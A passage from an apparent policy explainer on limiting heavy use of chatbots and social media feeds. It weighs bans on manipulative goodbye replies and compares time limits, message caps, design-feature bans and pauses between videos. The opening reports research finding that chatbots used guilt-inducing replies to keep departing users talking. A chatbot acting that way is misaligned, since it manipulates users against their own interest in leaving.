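China's requirement that chatbots let people end a conversation has better support, because De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people talking without adding to their enjoyment. Users would lose almost nothing if such replies were banned. In the United States, companies would probably argue that a ban restricts what a chatbot may say, but they might find it awkward to defend a right to make customers feel guilty for leaving.

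### Minutes, messages or features

New York could measure a cup in ounces. A limit on software needs a unit too, and each of the obvious candidates misses something.

| Unit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Very long use, whatever the cause | How people spend the time; use of other services |
| Messages | Long exchanges with a chatbot | Long messages, voice calls, passive scrolling |
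| Features | Designs that make it hard to stop | New designs with the same effect |

Time limits are easy to understand, and parents already use them. They work best against extreme use, where the activity matters less because the child is losing sleep. The period a limit covers matters as well as the number of hours. The New Mexico order against Meta allows 90 hours a month, an average of three hours a day, but a teenager could use all 90 in nine days at ten hours a day. A daily limit prevents that, but it also stops a child who was busy all week from spending extra time online on a free Saturday.

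A cap on messages suits AI companions better than feeds, and companies already count messages to control the cost of free accounts. But 50 short replies may take less time than five long ones, and a company could make each reply longer. A sudden cut-off could also leave a distressed user alone in the middle of a conversation. The cap would need an exception for emergencies, or a gradual ending like the one Character.AI used when it withdrew open-ended chats from teenagers.

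Limits on design features most directly address what critics object to. If autoplay and endless scrolling cause the overuse described in the lawsuits, removing them helps everyone who has trouble stopping and takes much less from people who don't. Laws that define platforms by their features have also done better in American courts than Virginia's law, which lists exempt subjects. However, companies can invent replacements faster than legislators can ban them. The EU's broader duty to reduce risk deals with this problem but makes it less clear what is allowed.

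Britain limits both the stake and the speed of online slots, and lawmakers could slow video feeds in a similar way. Someone watching 15-second videos can see 240 in an hour. A five-second pause after each one would reduce that to 180 and give the viewer a chance to stop each time. No government has tried this, and some viewers might stay longer to see the same number of videos. A platform could test whether they do in a few weeks by giving the pause to a random group of users and measuring their total time, including time on other apps.
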